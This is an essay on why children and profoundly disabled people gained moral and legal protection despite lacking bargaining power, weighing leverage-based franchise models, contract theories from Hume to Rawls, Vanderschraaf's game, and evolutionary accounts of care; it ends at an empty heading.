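# How children and disabled people gained moral and legal protection without bargaining power

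## Leverage, reciprocity and why these two groups are a test

Over the past two centuries, most countries have passed laws to protect slaves, factory workers, women, children, disabled people and others who once had little legal defence against those with power over them. A common explanation is bargaining power. Workers could strike and crowds could riot, and the people in charge eventually decided that conceding would do them less harm than resisting. The explanation also includes reciprocity, the idea that people deal fairly with those who can benefit them in return.

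Neither leverage nor reciprocity seems to explain why newborn babies are protected. A newborn cannot strike, vote, fight or repay, yet killing one is murder. In English law, the victim of murder can be any human being "born alive and breathing through its own lungs", according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. The victim's age makes no difference, nor does what they may have done for others. The one qualification is that a mother who kills her child in its first twelve months can plead infanticide if the after-effects of birth or lactation had disturbed the balance of her mind. Prosecutors must then disprove the plea beyond reasonable doubt, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Mothers who kill* explains. The plea depends on the mother's state of mind, and a father or nurse who killed the same baby could not use it.

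### Terms

Psychologists and philosophers often speak of a "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare people think worth caring about. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues note in *When development constricts our moral circle* (2025) that neither field has an agreed definition of this concern, and they define it as a sense of obligation to help or protect others. A narrower idea, moral inclusion, is more useful for questions of law. It means treating a being's interests as limits on what others may do to it, for its own sake. A law against injuring another man's slave does not meet this definition, because it limits what people may do to the slave for the owner's sake.

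Leverage is the ability to make others better or worse off in response to how they treat you, through threats, votes, labour or repayment. A hungry baby's crying is close to leverage, since it keeps the parents awake until they feed it, but it works only on people who are within earshot and have decided to stay, so it can't influence a parliament. Babies do have proxies, people who use their own leverage for someone who has none, such as a parent who sues a hospital or a legislator who drafts a bill.

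The leverage account is the view that groups gain protection because of leverage.

### The franchise model

The best worked-out theory of this kind concerns the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would predictably use it to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could make no other believable concession to prevent it.

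The model has a rich elite, which starts in power, and a poor majority. In each period the poor are able to revolt with probability *q*, for example because a slump has led them to protest. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy's capital and leaves a fraction *μ*. If *H* is the total capital, *A* the income from each unit of it and *λ* the poor's share of the population, each poor person can expect *μAH/λ* in every period after a revolution. In periods when the poor are too disorganised to revolt, *μ* is zero, so they would gain nothing by trying.

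When revolution is a real threat, the elite can give the poor money or the vote. Money is cheaper for the elite because they can stop paying once the threat has passed, and the poor know this. The amount the elite can pay in one period is also limited, because very high taxes would drive people out of the taxed market and into untaxed work at home. If threats are rare (*q* is low), even the highest possible payment, made only in periods of threat, is worth less to the poor than a revolution. The elite then have to give the vote, which lets the majority set taxes in quiet periods as well. If threats are common, the poor can count on being paid again soon, and the elite can keep power by paying.

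So, oddly, a very well-organised poor population may get welfare instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and got Bismarck's welfare state while a narrow Prussian elite went on governing. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. To illustrate the motive for extending it, they quote the British prime minister Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

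The central proposition of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper needed correction. Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy* describes the correction they wrote. When *q* is neither high nor low, the elite sometimes extend the vote and sometimes gamble on waiting, and revolutions occasionally happen. The corrected result appears in Acemoglu's 2026 lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), elites also have a third option, repression, and they create democracy only when repression is costly enough and their promises are not believable.

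A newborn can never revolt, so in the model *q* is zero, every period is quiet, and the elite does best by transferring nothing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) published a simplified one-period version when the two economists shared the Nobel prize with Simon Johnson, and it gives the same result. In that version, people who pose no threat keep only the income they can hide from the tax collector, and a newborn has no income to hide. Much the same reasoning lies behind the claim that AI will remove institutions' reasons to care for people. But Acemoglu and Robinson never offered the model as a theory of infants' rights, and the zero transfer follows from an assumption that all the players care only about their own income.

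They also allow for other causes, and think British women got the vote in 1918 and 1928 mostly because attitudes to women had changed. They reason that women's votes would not shift much money from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist. That is quite a large concession for this report's question, because it means values can be enough to get a group included when those in power have little to lose.

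The evidence that the model explains democratization is mixed. The Academy's review cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, who recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that such events made franchise extension in other countries considerably more likely. But *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) examined the democratizations since 1800 and found that theories of deliberate choice by rulers, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, together fitted only 22 to 39 percent of them, depending on the definition of democracy. Rulers' mistakes contributed in 67 to 85 percent. Treisman also cites a check of 16 Western cases by Art (2012), in which fear of revolution was clearly present in two and possibly in three more. The Academy objects that Treisman defines mistakes extremely broadly, and that he ruled out deliberate choice by definition wherever one set of autocrats had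 replaced another before the reform. Both sides agree that unrest usually came first, but the evidence that rulers then worked out a bargain is much weaker.

The Broadstreet post's author and three colleagues studied the elected district assemblies that Russia's tsarist government set up in 1864, comparing the peasants' share of seats across 365 districts. Peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often in the previous twelve years. The model implies this, since frequent rebels can extract money without needing seats. But it also implies that unrest should have done more for school-building in districts without an assembly, and the data pointed the other way. The author's preferred guess is that officials did not want to give rebellious peasants influence within the state. If that is right, leverage can also reduce a group's protection.

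### Three versions of the leverage account

The strict version counts only the group's own leverage. It is easy to test, and laws against killing newborns seem to be a counterexample.

Most people who like the leverage account would therefore retreat to the broad version, which adds the leverage of allies and the interests of the powerful. Babies have parents who vote, and governments want future taxpayers. This version is reasonable and surely true in part, but it can explain any outcome. Suppose a parliament bans children from cotton mills. Defenders of the broad version could say that trade unions supported the ban to reduce competition for jobs, or that big mill owners supported it to ruin the small ones. If the ban had failed, they could point to the owners' desire for cheap labour. Since people with power pass all the laws, one can always find a powerful person who gained something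 from a given law.

There are two ways to test the broad version of the leverage account. One is to name the interest in advance, then check whether protection appears where that interest is present and fades when it fades. The other is to ask why the proxy acted. A mother who votes for whichever party will fund her disabled son's care has real leverage, but she uses it because she loves him. Her vote explains how he got care, but not why she wanted him to have it. Anyone who counts her case as a success for the leverage account concedes most of what its opponents believe.

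The modest version is only that leverage makes protection more likely and more extensive. It is the hardest version to object to and probably the closest to what most historians think. It is compatible with any amount of genuine concern, but the case of the Russian peasants suggests that it could still be false in some cases.

### What the protected groups can do

"Children" and "disabled people" are categories too coarse for a test, because some of their members have plenty of leverage.

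Working children have some bargaining power, because an employer who depends on their labor loses money when they stop working. Children have sometimes used this power. In 1899, New York's newsboys refused to sell two of the city's biggest papers and won a concession on unsold copies. Their power was limited, since they could not vote and were easy to replace and to hit. But because working children have some, a law protecting them is not clear evidence against even the strict version of the view that protection depends on bargaining power.

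Physically disabled adults have more leverage. They vote, sue and demonstrate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* credits a civil rights movement with establishing disability as a category in antidiscrimination law. They have less power as workers. In 2009, almost twenty years after the Americans with Disabilities Act, 19.2 percent of disabled Americans had jobs, against 64.5 percent of other Americans, so a strike would have put little pressure on most employers. The encyclopedia attributes such gaps largely to exclusion and stigma, so a group's leverage depends partly on how others already treat it. On the whole, this group's victories fit the leverage account.

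Infants are a good test of the strict version but a poor test of the broad one, because nearly all of them will become adults, and adults have leverage. An ill-treated child may grow up to take revenge or to abandon its parents in their old age. This threat doesn't protect infants from being killed, since a dead child can't retaliate. The only future leverage left against killing is the infant's value as a future worker, which an infant with a fatal illness lacks.

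People with profound intellectual disability may never speak, work or understand what a vote is. They have no leverage of their own and no prospect of any. Philosophers have recognized this difficulty at least since David Hume wrote about creatures too weak to resist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes disability in general as a serious challenge to theories that base justice on mutual advantage or reciprocity. This group also comes closest to a clean test of the broad version, but the test is imperfect because most such people have relatives. Legislators also have an insurance motive, since any of them might have a disabled child or suffer a brain injury. The cleanest cases are probably people in institutions whose families have lost touch with them.

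### Four predictions

A test also needs a rule about what counts as protection. A family may dote on a disabled son, and a master may feed his apprentices well, without the son or the apprentices having any claim if the kindness stops. An enforceable right exists when somebody can go to a court or an inspector and compel the treatment, even if the family or master objects. A group can be treated kindly for centuries without having such a right. The franchise model relies on a similar distinction. The elite can stop the payments they make in a dangerous year whenever they choose, but the vote still counts after the danger has passed.

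Legal rights can fail to protect people in practice, though. The Academy's review describes how freed slaves in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but landowners kept much of the old labour system going through intimidation, disenfranchisement and limits on workers' movement. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish *de jure* power, which institutions grant, from *de facto* power, which a group has regardless of institutions. Infants and people with profound intellectual disability have neither, so how much their rights protect them depends on what their proxies do.

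The leverage account and its main rival, the view that people protect the powerless out of concern for them, differ on four points.

| | If leverage does the work | If concern does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Who campaigns | The group itself, or people who stand to gain | People with no stake, or who stand to lose |
| When protection arrives | After the group or its allies gain votes, organisation or economic value | After people learn of the suffering, change their minds or can better afford to help |
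| How much people give | Most to those who can press for it | Most to those who need it |
| What happens when conditions worsen | The weakest lose first, and protection ends with the interest behind it | Protection outlasts the interest, though it may shrink for everyone |

The third point is harder to check than it looks, because some protections cost almost nothing. Banning infanticide costs a state little, while supporting a severely disabled adult for fifty years costs a great deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, ending discrimination by race or sex usually costs employers almost nothing, whereas treating disabled people justly is sometimes expensive, though activists think the usual estimates are far too high. Costly protections for people who cannot press for them are therefore much better evidence of concern than cheap ones.

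Testing the modest version requires comparing people within the same group. If disabled adults who can vote and those who cannot both have enforceable rights, but the voters get more money for the same need, then leverage affects the amount of money and something else secures the basic rights.

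## Contract theories of justice and those who cannot repay

In the franchise model, people who pose no threat get nothing. David Hume had reached a similar conclusion about justice two and a half centuries earlier. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret provoking them. Hume wrote that we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. He thought that people keep the rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and that someone with complete power over another gains nothing by accepting limits on it.

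Theories that develop this thought are called theories of justice as mutual advantage. They hold that justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would each gain by keeping. The vulnerability objection is that, if so, nobody owes anything as a matter of justice to people who cannot contribute. Eriksson (2024, in Swedish) notes that philosophers have often thought this the most serious objection to the theory. Many people think justice matters most for those who would otherwise die, live in misery or depend on the shifting goodwill of others.

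Hume still recognised duties to the weak. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points to the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume says that a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man a duty to share with people in need. Sugden thinks Hume meant the father's duty to be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The law could also enforce such duties. In eighteenth-century Britain, every parish had to support its destitute and look after pauper children, which it funded by taxing local property. On Sugden's reading, humanity and justice differ only in what causes the feeling of obligation. We feel sympathy for a hungry child directly, whereas we disapprove of theft because we see the value of a general rule against it. So an enforceable right to care could exist even if it did not count as justice in Hume's sense.

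Hume also applied his example to Europeans in the Americas. He wrote that they had been tempted to imagine that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden finds it difficult to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume thought the Europeans had the facts wrong, since the native peoples could and did resist. But that argument would not protect a people who really were helpless.

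### Gauthier and Rawls

*Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark, 2009) illustrates what happens when justice comes from bargaining. Mary and Marty will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing if they can't. Mary hardly cares about the money and Marty is desperate, so she demands $75 and he accepts $25. Both are better off, and the split reflects how easily each could have walked away. If a third person came along whose presence did not increase the $100, Mary and Marty would have no reason to let him join.

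The philosopher David Gauthier developed a full moral theory on this basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He accepted its implication that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He had no such concern about the old, because they had earned their benefits by working earlier. He was more worried about medicine, which in his view allowed ever larger transfers to people who lower the average level of well-being. When a disabled person's services cost more than anything that person could produce, he thought it a euphemism to talk of enabling a productive life. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022) quotes a passage in which Gauthier asked what weight a reader's contrary intuitions could have if morality is to be part of rational choice.

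Gauthier had a decent motive for setting aside people's affection for one another. He feared that it lets others exploit them, and he credited feminist thought with making this clear. A wife might do all the housework because she loves her family. Gauthier's test is whether she would still benefit on balance if nobody could appeal to her feelings, and if she would not, the arrangement exploits her. This is a good question to ask about her marriage, but the same test gives her severely disabled child no claim on anyone, because what the child receives depends entirely on other people's feelings.

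Thomas Hobbes avoided the problem by asserting that all humans are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. Stark replies that this is plainly false of children and severely impaired people.

John Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice. "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", he wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked instead what principles people's representatives would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing the talents, social position or values of the people they represent. Without this knowledge, the representatives couldn't use those people's advantages to bargain for better terms. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and opportunities, and would allow inequalities of wealth only where these give the worst-off more than they would get under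 any other arrangement.

A representative who might be speaking for a severely disabled person would presumably want some insurance against that, but Rawls ruled out the possibility by assumption. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that all citizens can cooperate fully in society over a complete life, and he put aside "for the time being" any permanent disability severe enough to prevent it. In a 1980 article, he had also assumed that nobody has unusual needs that are especially difficult to meet, such as very expensive medical treatment. He planned to solve the simplest case first and extend the answer later.

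Gauthier concludes that people who cannot contribute are excluded, while Rawls postpones their case. Stark makes the difference precise by separating two senses of mutual advantage. In the strict sense, all contributors and only contributors gain from the rules. In the relaxed sense, all contributors gain, but others may too. Gauthier's bargainers have to insist on the strict sense, because they would lose something by sharing with a non-contributor and get nothing back. Rawls's representatives have no such reason, since they don't know whether the people they represent can contribute. Rawls gets the strict sense only by stipulating that everyone can.

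### The objections of Kittay, Nussbaum and Buchanan

Eva Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that designing a society's basic institutions for self-sufficient adults and turning to dependency afterwards distorts the result. A labour market designed for people with nobody to care for, for instance, puts every carer at a disadvantage. Everyone starts life dependent, many people end it that way, and somebody has to look after them. Kittay wanted one set of principles for everybody, with dependency included from the start.

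Stark, who defends Rawls, agrees with Kittay that Rawls's postponement of disability is a problem. Rawls treated disability much as he treated abortion, where he proposed to settle the case of mature adult women before moving on to harder ones. This works for abortion because the later cases draw on the same public values as the first. But Rawls justifies his principles of justice by what certain people would agree to, and their choice depends on what they are like. If the group choosing the principles includes only workers, its choice does not show what people unable to work would accept, even though they have to live under the same institutions.

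In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects that the contract tradition conflates two questions: who chooses the principles, and whose interests the principles are for. Because the parties choose rules for their own life together, anyone who can't take part in choosing is also left out of the group whose interests the principles are for. Nussbaum starts instead with a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, whatever that person produces. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) describes her approach as setting goals for how a society distributes the good rather than looking for a fair procedure.

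Defenders of mutual advantage can fairly reply that a theory that assumes everyone has equal claims will easily include disabled people, but anyone who doubts that they have claims will reject the assumption. Starting from self-interest is attractive because the doubter already accepts it. The disagreement is partly about whom a theory of justice has to convince. Nussbaum and Kittay are writing for people who already think that disabled people matter and want to know what follows, whereas Gauthier wanted an argument that would persuade someone who cared about nobody else.

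Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) contrasts two views of what gives a being moral claims. On the reciprocity view, claims depend on strategic capacities, meaning the ability to contribute to cooperation or disrupt it, so even able people keep their claims only as long as they keep those capacities. On the subject-centred view, claims depend on what the being is or can feel. Buchanan and Russell Powell later offered an evolutionary account of how subject-centred morality could have arisen.

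Usefulness also depends on choices that other people have made. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, gives the familiar example of a person who cannot walk, who is much less disabled where buildings have ramps. Someone who has trouble processing large amounts of information would manage better in an economy with more physical work. Self-interested able people would pay for changes that let more people contribute only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the changes cost. On a strict mutual-advantage theory, then, able people could choose arrangements under which others are useless, and owe them nothing as a result.

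### Attempts at repair

Stark has proposed two repairs to Rawls. In 2007 she suggested keeping the choice of basic principles as it was and including severely disabled people at the later stage, when the parties write a constitution. In 2009 she proposed reading Rawls's theory as half of a larger one. Contributors may take advantage of one another, so the rules among them would guarantee each a proper return. A second set of rules would cover relations between contributors and people who cannot contribute, where the danger is neglect and loss of standing. These rules would meet everyone's needs in a way that preserves their self-respect. Both sets would rest on the idea that people deserve equal concern simply because they are persons.

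This approach keeps Gauthier's reasonable worry about exploitation and drops the exclusion. But its second half, which would cover people who cannot work, does not exist yet, and it is hard to see how one could finish the first half, which covers workers, without it. What a society spends on people who cannot work comes out of what the workers would otherwise divide, so nobody can say what workers' proper return is until they know what the others will get. This is close to Kittay's original complaint, and Stark allows that adding the second half might require drastic changes to the first.

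A separate worry is that a theory may include people who cannot make agreements but give them unequal status. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, calls this "differential inclusion" and thinks solutions that include people on unequal terms fail for that reason. Stark's version would avoid this objection only if claims under the second set of rules were as strong as claims under the first.

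Stark's repair works less well for people with profound intellectual disabilities. For Rawls, a person is someone capable of having a sense of justice and a view of what makes life good. Stark acknowledges that some people who cannot cooperate lack these capacities. Basing justice on personhood therefore covers a physicist who cannot move, but not obviously someone who will never understand what a rule is. Cook proposes lowering the requirement for inclusion to the capacity to share goals with others, which includes children and people with many kinds of disability. A person playing a simple game with a carer might well qualify. Some people with the most severe impairments probably would not, and a newborn is at best a doubtful case.

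Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis keep the idea of a social contract but drop the bargaining. They point out that the legal idea behind bargaining theories, that a contract requires each side to receive something in exchange, dates only from the nineteenth century. Before then, courts could enforce an agreement if there was a sufficient reason for it, so people could bind themselves for someone else's sake. Silvers and Francis see the social contract as a project for building trust. People who can't bargain can still trust and be trusted, which helps create a climate of confidence in which everyone is more willing to take the risks of cooperating. Disabled people therefore contribute to this shared climate rather than to the particular people who help them.

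They prefer this to Kittay's and Nussbaum's approaches, which in their view cast disabled people as passive recipients. They also object to treating justice as mainly a matter of dividing up goods. In *Tennessee v. Lane*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2004, one plaintiff was a wheelchair user who had gone to jail for failing to crawl back up the courthouse stairs after a recess, while county officials stood by laughing. He lacked access to the courts, which a larger share of the social product would not have given him.

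Eriksson doubts that the trust argument applies to everyone. Able people can also trust one another, so a self-interested society doesn't need its severely disabled members to build trust, and the extra trust they bring may be worth less than their care costs. As with other people, only some of them show goodwill to others.

One could answer that people feel more secure when they see their society protect those it could safely neglect. A healthy worker who sees this learns that his own treatment will not depend on his staying healthy. This is probably partly right, but a government could provide the same reassurance more cheaply by looking after people who become disabled as adults and neglecting those disabled from birth, since no healthy worker can join the second group. It could also neglect people whom the public never sees.

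Two other attempts to fix contract theory have similar problems. One gives disabled people standing because able people love them. Eriksson replies that parents die, and that a person whose survival depends on making someone else feel loved is easy to abuse. The other counts obeying the law as a contribution, since even people who cannot work can refrain from theft and violence. But others have no reason to reward the restraint of someone too disabled to do any damage, and people who cannot work need food and care as well as protection from theft and violence.

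### Vanderschraaf's game

Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who uses game theory, made the most careful attempt to solve the problem from within the theory. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), he calls rules mutually advantageous when people's interests partly conflict, everyone who keeps the rules does better than if nobody kept them, and each person can expect others to show him restraint if he keeps the rules and to stop if he breaks them.

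Most writers add that only contributors may share in the benefits. Vanderschraaf noticed that this doesn't follow from denying benefits to rule-breakers, though it seems to, because a person who is unable to pursue any interests neither keeps the rules nor breaks them. A society has to withhold benefits from those who refuse to contribute, or everyone would refuse, but it can still give benefits to those who are unable to contribute.

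To prove that self-interested people could live by such rules, Vanderschraaf constructed the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game. Eriksson describes how it works:

1. In each period, the game pairs every member of a community with a new partner. Some members are active in that period and some are inactive, which stands for being ill, very young or disabled.
2. An active member is either a provider, who produces a good, or an active recipient. An inactive member can only receive. Chance decides the roles.
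3. A provider who meets an active recipient offers a share of the good. The recipient can accept the offer or reject it, and rejecting it destroys the good for both. Economists call this an Ultimatum game.
4. A provider who meets an inactive recipient divides the good however he likes, and the recipient can do nothing about it. This is a Dictator game, which experimenters have often run with real people and money.

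A purely selfish provider would keep everything at the fourth step. The other players prevent this by tracking who is innocent and who is guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent. Providers give half to every innocent partner, active or not, and nothing to a guilty one. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. So although an inactive partner cannot punish a man who cheats him, the cheater gets nothing when he is later a recipient, and loses the whole good when he is a provider facing an active partner.

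Everyone in the game who is sometimes active is also sometimes inactive. Over time, these people do better if providers always share equally than if providers keep everything or share only with active partners. Vanderschraaf also considered an unlucky person who meets an inactive partner every time he provides. Even this person does better under equal sharing than under sharing only with active partners, as long as he is inactive more than about 29 percent of the time. Since equal sharing covers all inactive people, it also covers those who are inactive all their lives.

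The arrangement depends on people finding out who cheated whom. An active recipient can complain about a bad offer, but someone else has to notice a bad offer made to a person who never speaks.

### An illustration with numbers

A simpler version of the game, with numbers invented for illustration, makes its result easier to see. When one person helps another, the helper loses 1 and the other person gains 5. In each period, an able person has a 0.5 probability of receiving help, a 0.5 probability of being asked to help another able person, and a 0.1 probability of being asked to help a vulnerable person who can never help anybody. Nobody gets two requests in the same period. If a person refuses a request, nobody helps him from the next period onward.

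An able person who always complies gains on average

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 per period.

Suppose a vulnerable person now asks him for help. Refusing saves him 1 today but loses him 1.9 in every later period. The discount factor *δ* is the weight he gives to the next period relative to this one, though it can also stand for the chance that there will be a next period. His later losses are worth 1.9*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so he does at least as well by helping if this is at least 1. That holds whenever *δ* is at least 1/2.9, or about 0.35, so even someone who values next month at half as much as this month would comply. Nobody needs persuading to carry out the punishment, since refusing to help a cheat saves the cost of helping.

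If the norm instead requires people to help only the able, with no penalty for refusing a vulnerable person, an able person's average gain rises to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.0, and complying is in that person's interest when *δ* is at least 1/3. With one vulnerable person for every five able ones, the two norms compare as follows.

| | Norm that includes the vulnerable | Norm that excludes them |
|---|---|---|
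| Average gain of an able person per period | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Average gain of a vulnerable person per period | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lowest discount factor at which compliance pays | about 0.35 | about 0.33 |

Both norms are stable. Where people include the vulnerable, anyone who stops helping them loses far more than he saves. Where people exclude them, anyone who starts helping them gives up 1 each time and gets nothing back. Self-interest keeps each society as it is but doesn't explain how it came to include or exclude the vulnerable. If the able could all meet and renegotiate, self-interest would favour exclusion. They would each gain 0.1 per period, and the vulnerable would lose everything.

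The able give up very little here because each request takes only one unit of care, but a severely disabled adult may need much more. If each request from a vulnerable person took 10 units, an able person's average gain under the inclusive norm would fall to 1.0, and meeting such a request would be worthwhile for them only at a discount factor of about 0.91 or more. If each request took 20 units, the able would do no better than with no cooperation at all.

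Eriksson makes essentially this criticism of Vanderschraaf. She accepts that rational egoists can share with the vulnerable but argues that he gives them no reason to choose rules that require it. When egoists can identify the people who will never contribute, they do better by sharing equally among everyone else, because the same total is divided among fewer people. Most children would still get a share, as would people with temporary illnesses. People who become severely disabled as adults might get one through some form of social insurance, but those disabled from birth would not.

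The punishments don't help Vanderschraaf here, since with suitable punishments self-interested people can keep up almost any practice. They could all bring food to a statue every week if anyone who didn't lost the help of his neighbours. Vanderschraaf himself saw a related difficulty in his 2011 paper *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, where he concluded that without the contribution requirement his theory might extend to embryos and some animals, and that its real problem could be including too much.

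Eriksson adds that dropping the contribution requirement is a moral choice, made because the alternative looks unjust. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier's assumption that bargainers start out respecting one another's property, arguing that it put moral rights into the theory before the bargaining began. Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf has done the same on behalf of the vulnerable.

One possible defence of Vanderschraaf is that his players need not be egoists. Eriksson reads him as assuming that they are, but Van Schoelandt quotes a passage where he says his definition does not presuppose purely egoistic preferences. If players may care about other people, they have an obvious reason to prefer the inclusive norm. But then they choose the norm out of concern for others, and mutual advantage only helps to enforce it.

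### Possible, guaranteed and likely protection

Eriksson and Van Schoelandt both published articles in *Synthese* in 2022. Van Schoelandt is more sympathetic to mutual advantage, and he divides the vulnerability objection into three claims. The first is that a mutual-advantage society cannot protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game refutes this, since one counterexample is enough. The second is that such a society isn't guaranteed to protect them. Van Schoelandt concedes this but argues that a guarantee is too much to demand of a theory of justice. The third is that such a society probably won't protect them. He treats this as a question for further research into the conditions that make inclusion more or less likely.

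He is right that no theory can guarantee good behaviour, but the critics can agree and still want a theory by which bad behaviour counts as unjust. In the illustration above, the society that leaves its vulnerable members with nothing breaks no rule of justice as mutual advantage, because every able person gains from its rules and has reason to keep them. Gauthier could accept this result, but it is harder for Vanderschraaf to accept because he set out to answer the objection.

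Van Schoelandt also leaves aside whether the vulnerable are themselves owed justice or merely receive its benefits. In the illustration, an able person helps a vulnerable one because, if he didn't, other able people would stop helping him. The vulnerable person gets real and fairly dependable help, but the helper's reasons don't concern that person's own interests. A society could therefore provide very good care on this basis without morally including the people who receive it.

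Whether protection is likely is mostly an empirical question, but the illustration suggests some conditions that favor it. Inclusion is less of a burden on the able when vulnerable people are few and their care takes few resources. It is easier to enforce when people expect to deal with one another for a long time. Protection is also more likely if nobody can tell who will recover, because the able must then choose between helping everyone in need and helping no one. Eriksson thinks this last condition usually fails, since it is rather easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled.

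### Justifying inclusion and explaining it

Mutual advantage is better at explaining why people included the vulnerable than at showing that self-interest gives them a good enough reason to do so. Vanderschraaf has described his project as mainly explanatory, and Eriksson thinks this is the more promising way to interpret it. She suggests that over evolutionary time, people who shared with those in need did well on the whole, and that working out which of the needy would never repay took more attention and memory than it was worth. So humans developed a general inclination to share with anyone in need, including people who can't return the favour. This inclination can still benefit sharers overall, even though they give some people more than they get back.

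Sugden has another explanation, which needs much less time. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities took up a collection when one of them was too sick or injured to work. In Sugden's model of this practice, a worker is in good standing if he has paid when he should have, and only workers in good standing receive help. If the group also treats members who can never pay as always in good standing, it is still in each worker's interest to follow the practice, as long as there are not too many such members.

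Sugden does not think this makes the relationship mutually advantageous, because two self-interested people would never strike such a deal if one could not help the other. But he can easily imagine how a group that already had a collection might come to include people who cannot pay. It is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should pay" to "everyone who is not sick should pay if they can". Or the members may feel that it would be inhumane to exclude someone who cannot meet the entry requirement through no fault of his own. Once the wider rule exists, self-interest and the sense of obligation both support it.

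In both accounts, people who could benefit each other built the practice, and habit or compassion then extended it to people who could offer no such benefit. The leverage account would then explain why the practice existed but not why it was extended.

Neither account justifies the outcome. A man who accepts Eriksson's explanation might decide that his concern for a permanently disabled stranger is left over from a time when nobody could make a diagnosis, and ask why he should keep it. Answering him requires an argument like Nussbaum's or Kittay's about what we owe people regardless of what they can do for us. But such an argument could be correct without having influenced any law, so finding out why legislators acted requires studying the legislators themselves.

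The explanations at least lead to different predictions. If people share with everyone because sorting them is too much trouble, protection should weaken once sorting becomes easy, for example when doctors can identify a lifelong disability at birth. If inclusion spreads from mutual insurance schemes, it should come first in places where contributors already have such schemes. And if people act from humanity in Hume's sense, a society without any insurance scheme should still look after some members who will obviously never recover.

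## Evolutionary arguments and prehistoric evidence of care

Eriksson suggested that early humans shared with anyone in need because working out who would never repay them was more trouble than it was worth. Biologists and anthropologists have other explanations of why humans look after one another, and these differ on which children and disabled adults people would have excluded from care.

### Kinship, repayment, reputation and shared child-rearing

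Relatives share genes, so a gene that inclines people to help their relatives can spread even if the helpers have fewer surviving offspring as a result. This process is called kin selection. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours such help when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two people, *b* is the number of surviving offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper loses. Relatedness is 1/2 for a parent and child, 1/4 for an aunt and niece, and 1/8 for first cousins.

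Suppose, with invented numbers, that feeding a niece reduces an aunt's expected number of children by 0.2 and increases the niece's by 1. Hamilton's rule multiplies the niece's gain by her relatedness to the aunt, which is a quarter. The result, 0.25, is more than 0.2, so selection favours feeding her. If an impairment halves the niece's chance of ever having children, the weighted gain falls to 0.125 and selection favours letting her go hungry. Kin selection therefore predicts a great deal of care for healthy children and very little for a child who will never reproduce. But people act on feelings rather than on Hamilton's rule, and a mother's love for her son need not closely follow his chances of having children.

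Direct reciprocity is help given in expectation of a return. It benefits the helper when the value of the return, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is greater than what the helper gives up. Hunters have good reason to help each other on these terms. *Calculated or caring?* (Spikins, Needham and colleagues, 2018) cites research on the Ache of Paraguay, whose men are too ill or injured to hunt about a third of the time. Among the Shiwiar of Ecuador, around half of adults have been laid up for a month or more and would have died without help. Reciprocity explains why people would feed a hunter with a broken leg, but not why they would feed a man who will never recover and has nothing else to offer. An infant could return its carers' help only many years later.

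Reputation can explain care for people who cannot repay it, because the return comes from onlookers. Spikins and colleagues point out that an injured person gives everyone else a chance to show generosity, and that the Ache most willingly look after old hunters who were generous when young. But the problem Eriksson found in Vanderschraaf's game applies here too, since onlookers could just as well admire a man for feeding good hunters and think him a fool for feeding anybody else. Spikins and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that someone who calculates a sick friend's value looks untrustworthy, because people want partners who won't make the same calculation about them.

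Clarke (2019) proposes in *The Space Between* that morality began with shared child-rearing. Hunter-gatherer children depend on others for food for about 15 years, yet their mothers give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. A mother would often have had two or three dependent children at once, so she needed help from grandmothers, older children, fathers and unrelated members of the group. These helpers had to work out what an infant who couldn't speak wanted, and stay patient when it screamed. The urge to nurture misfires easily, as when an animal adopts another's young, so it could have extended to unrelated children and perhaps to helpless adults. But mothers give care only when their own circumstances allow it, so on this theory the same people could be very generous carers and sometimes abandon a child.

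### The inclusivist anomaly

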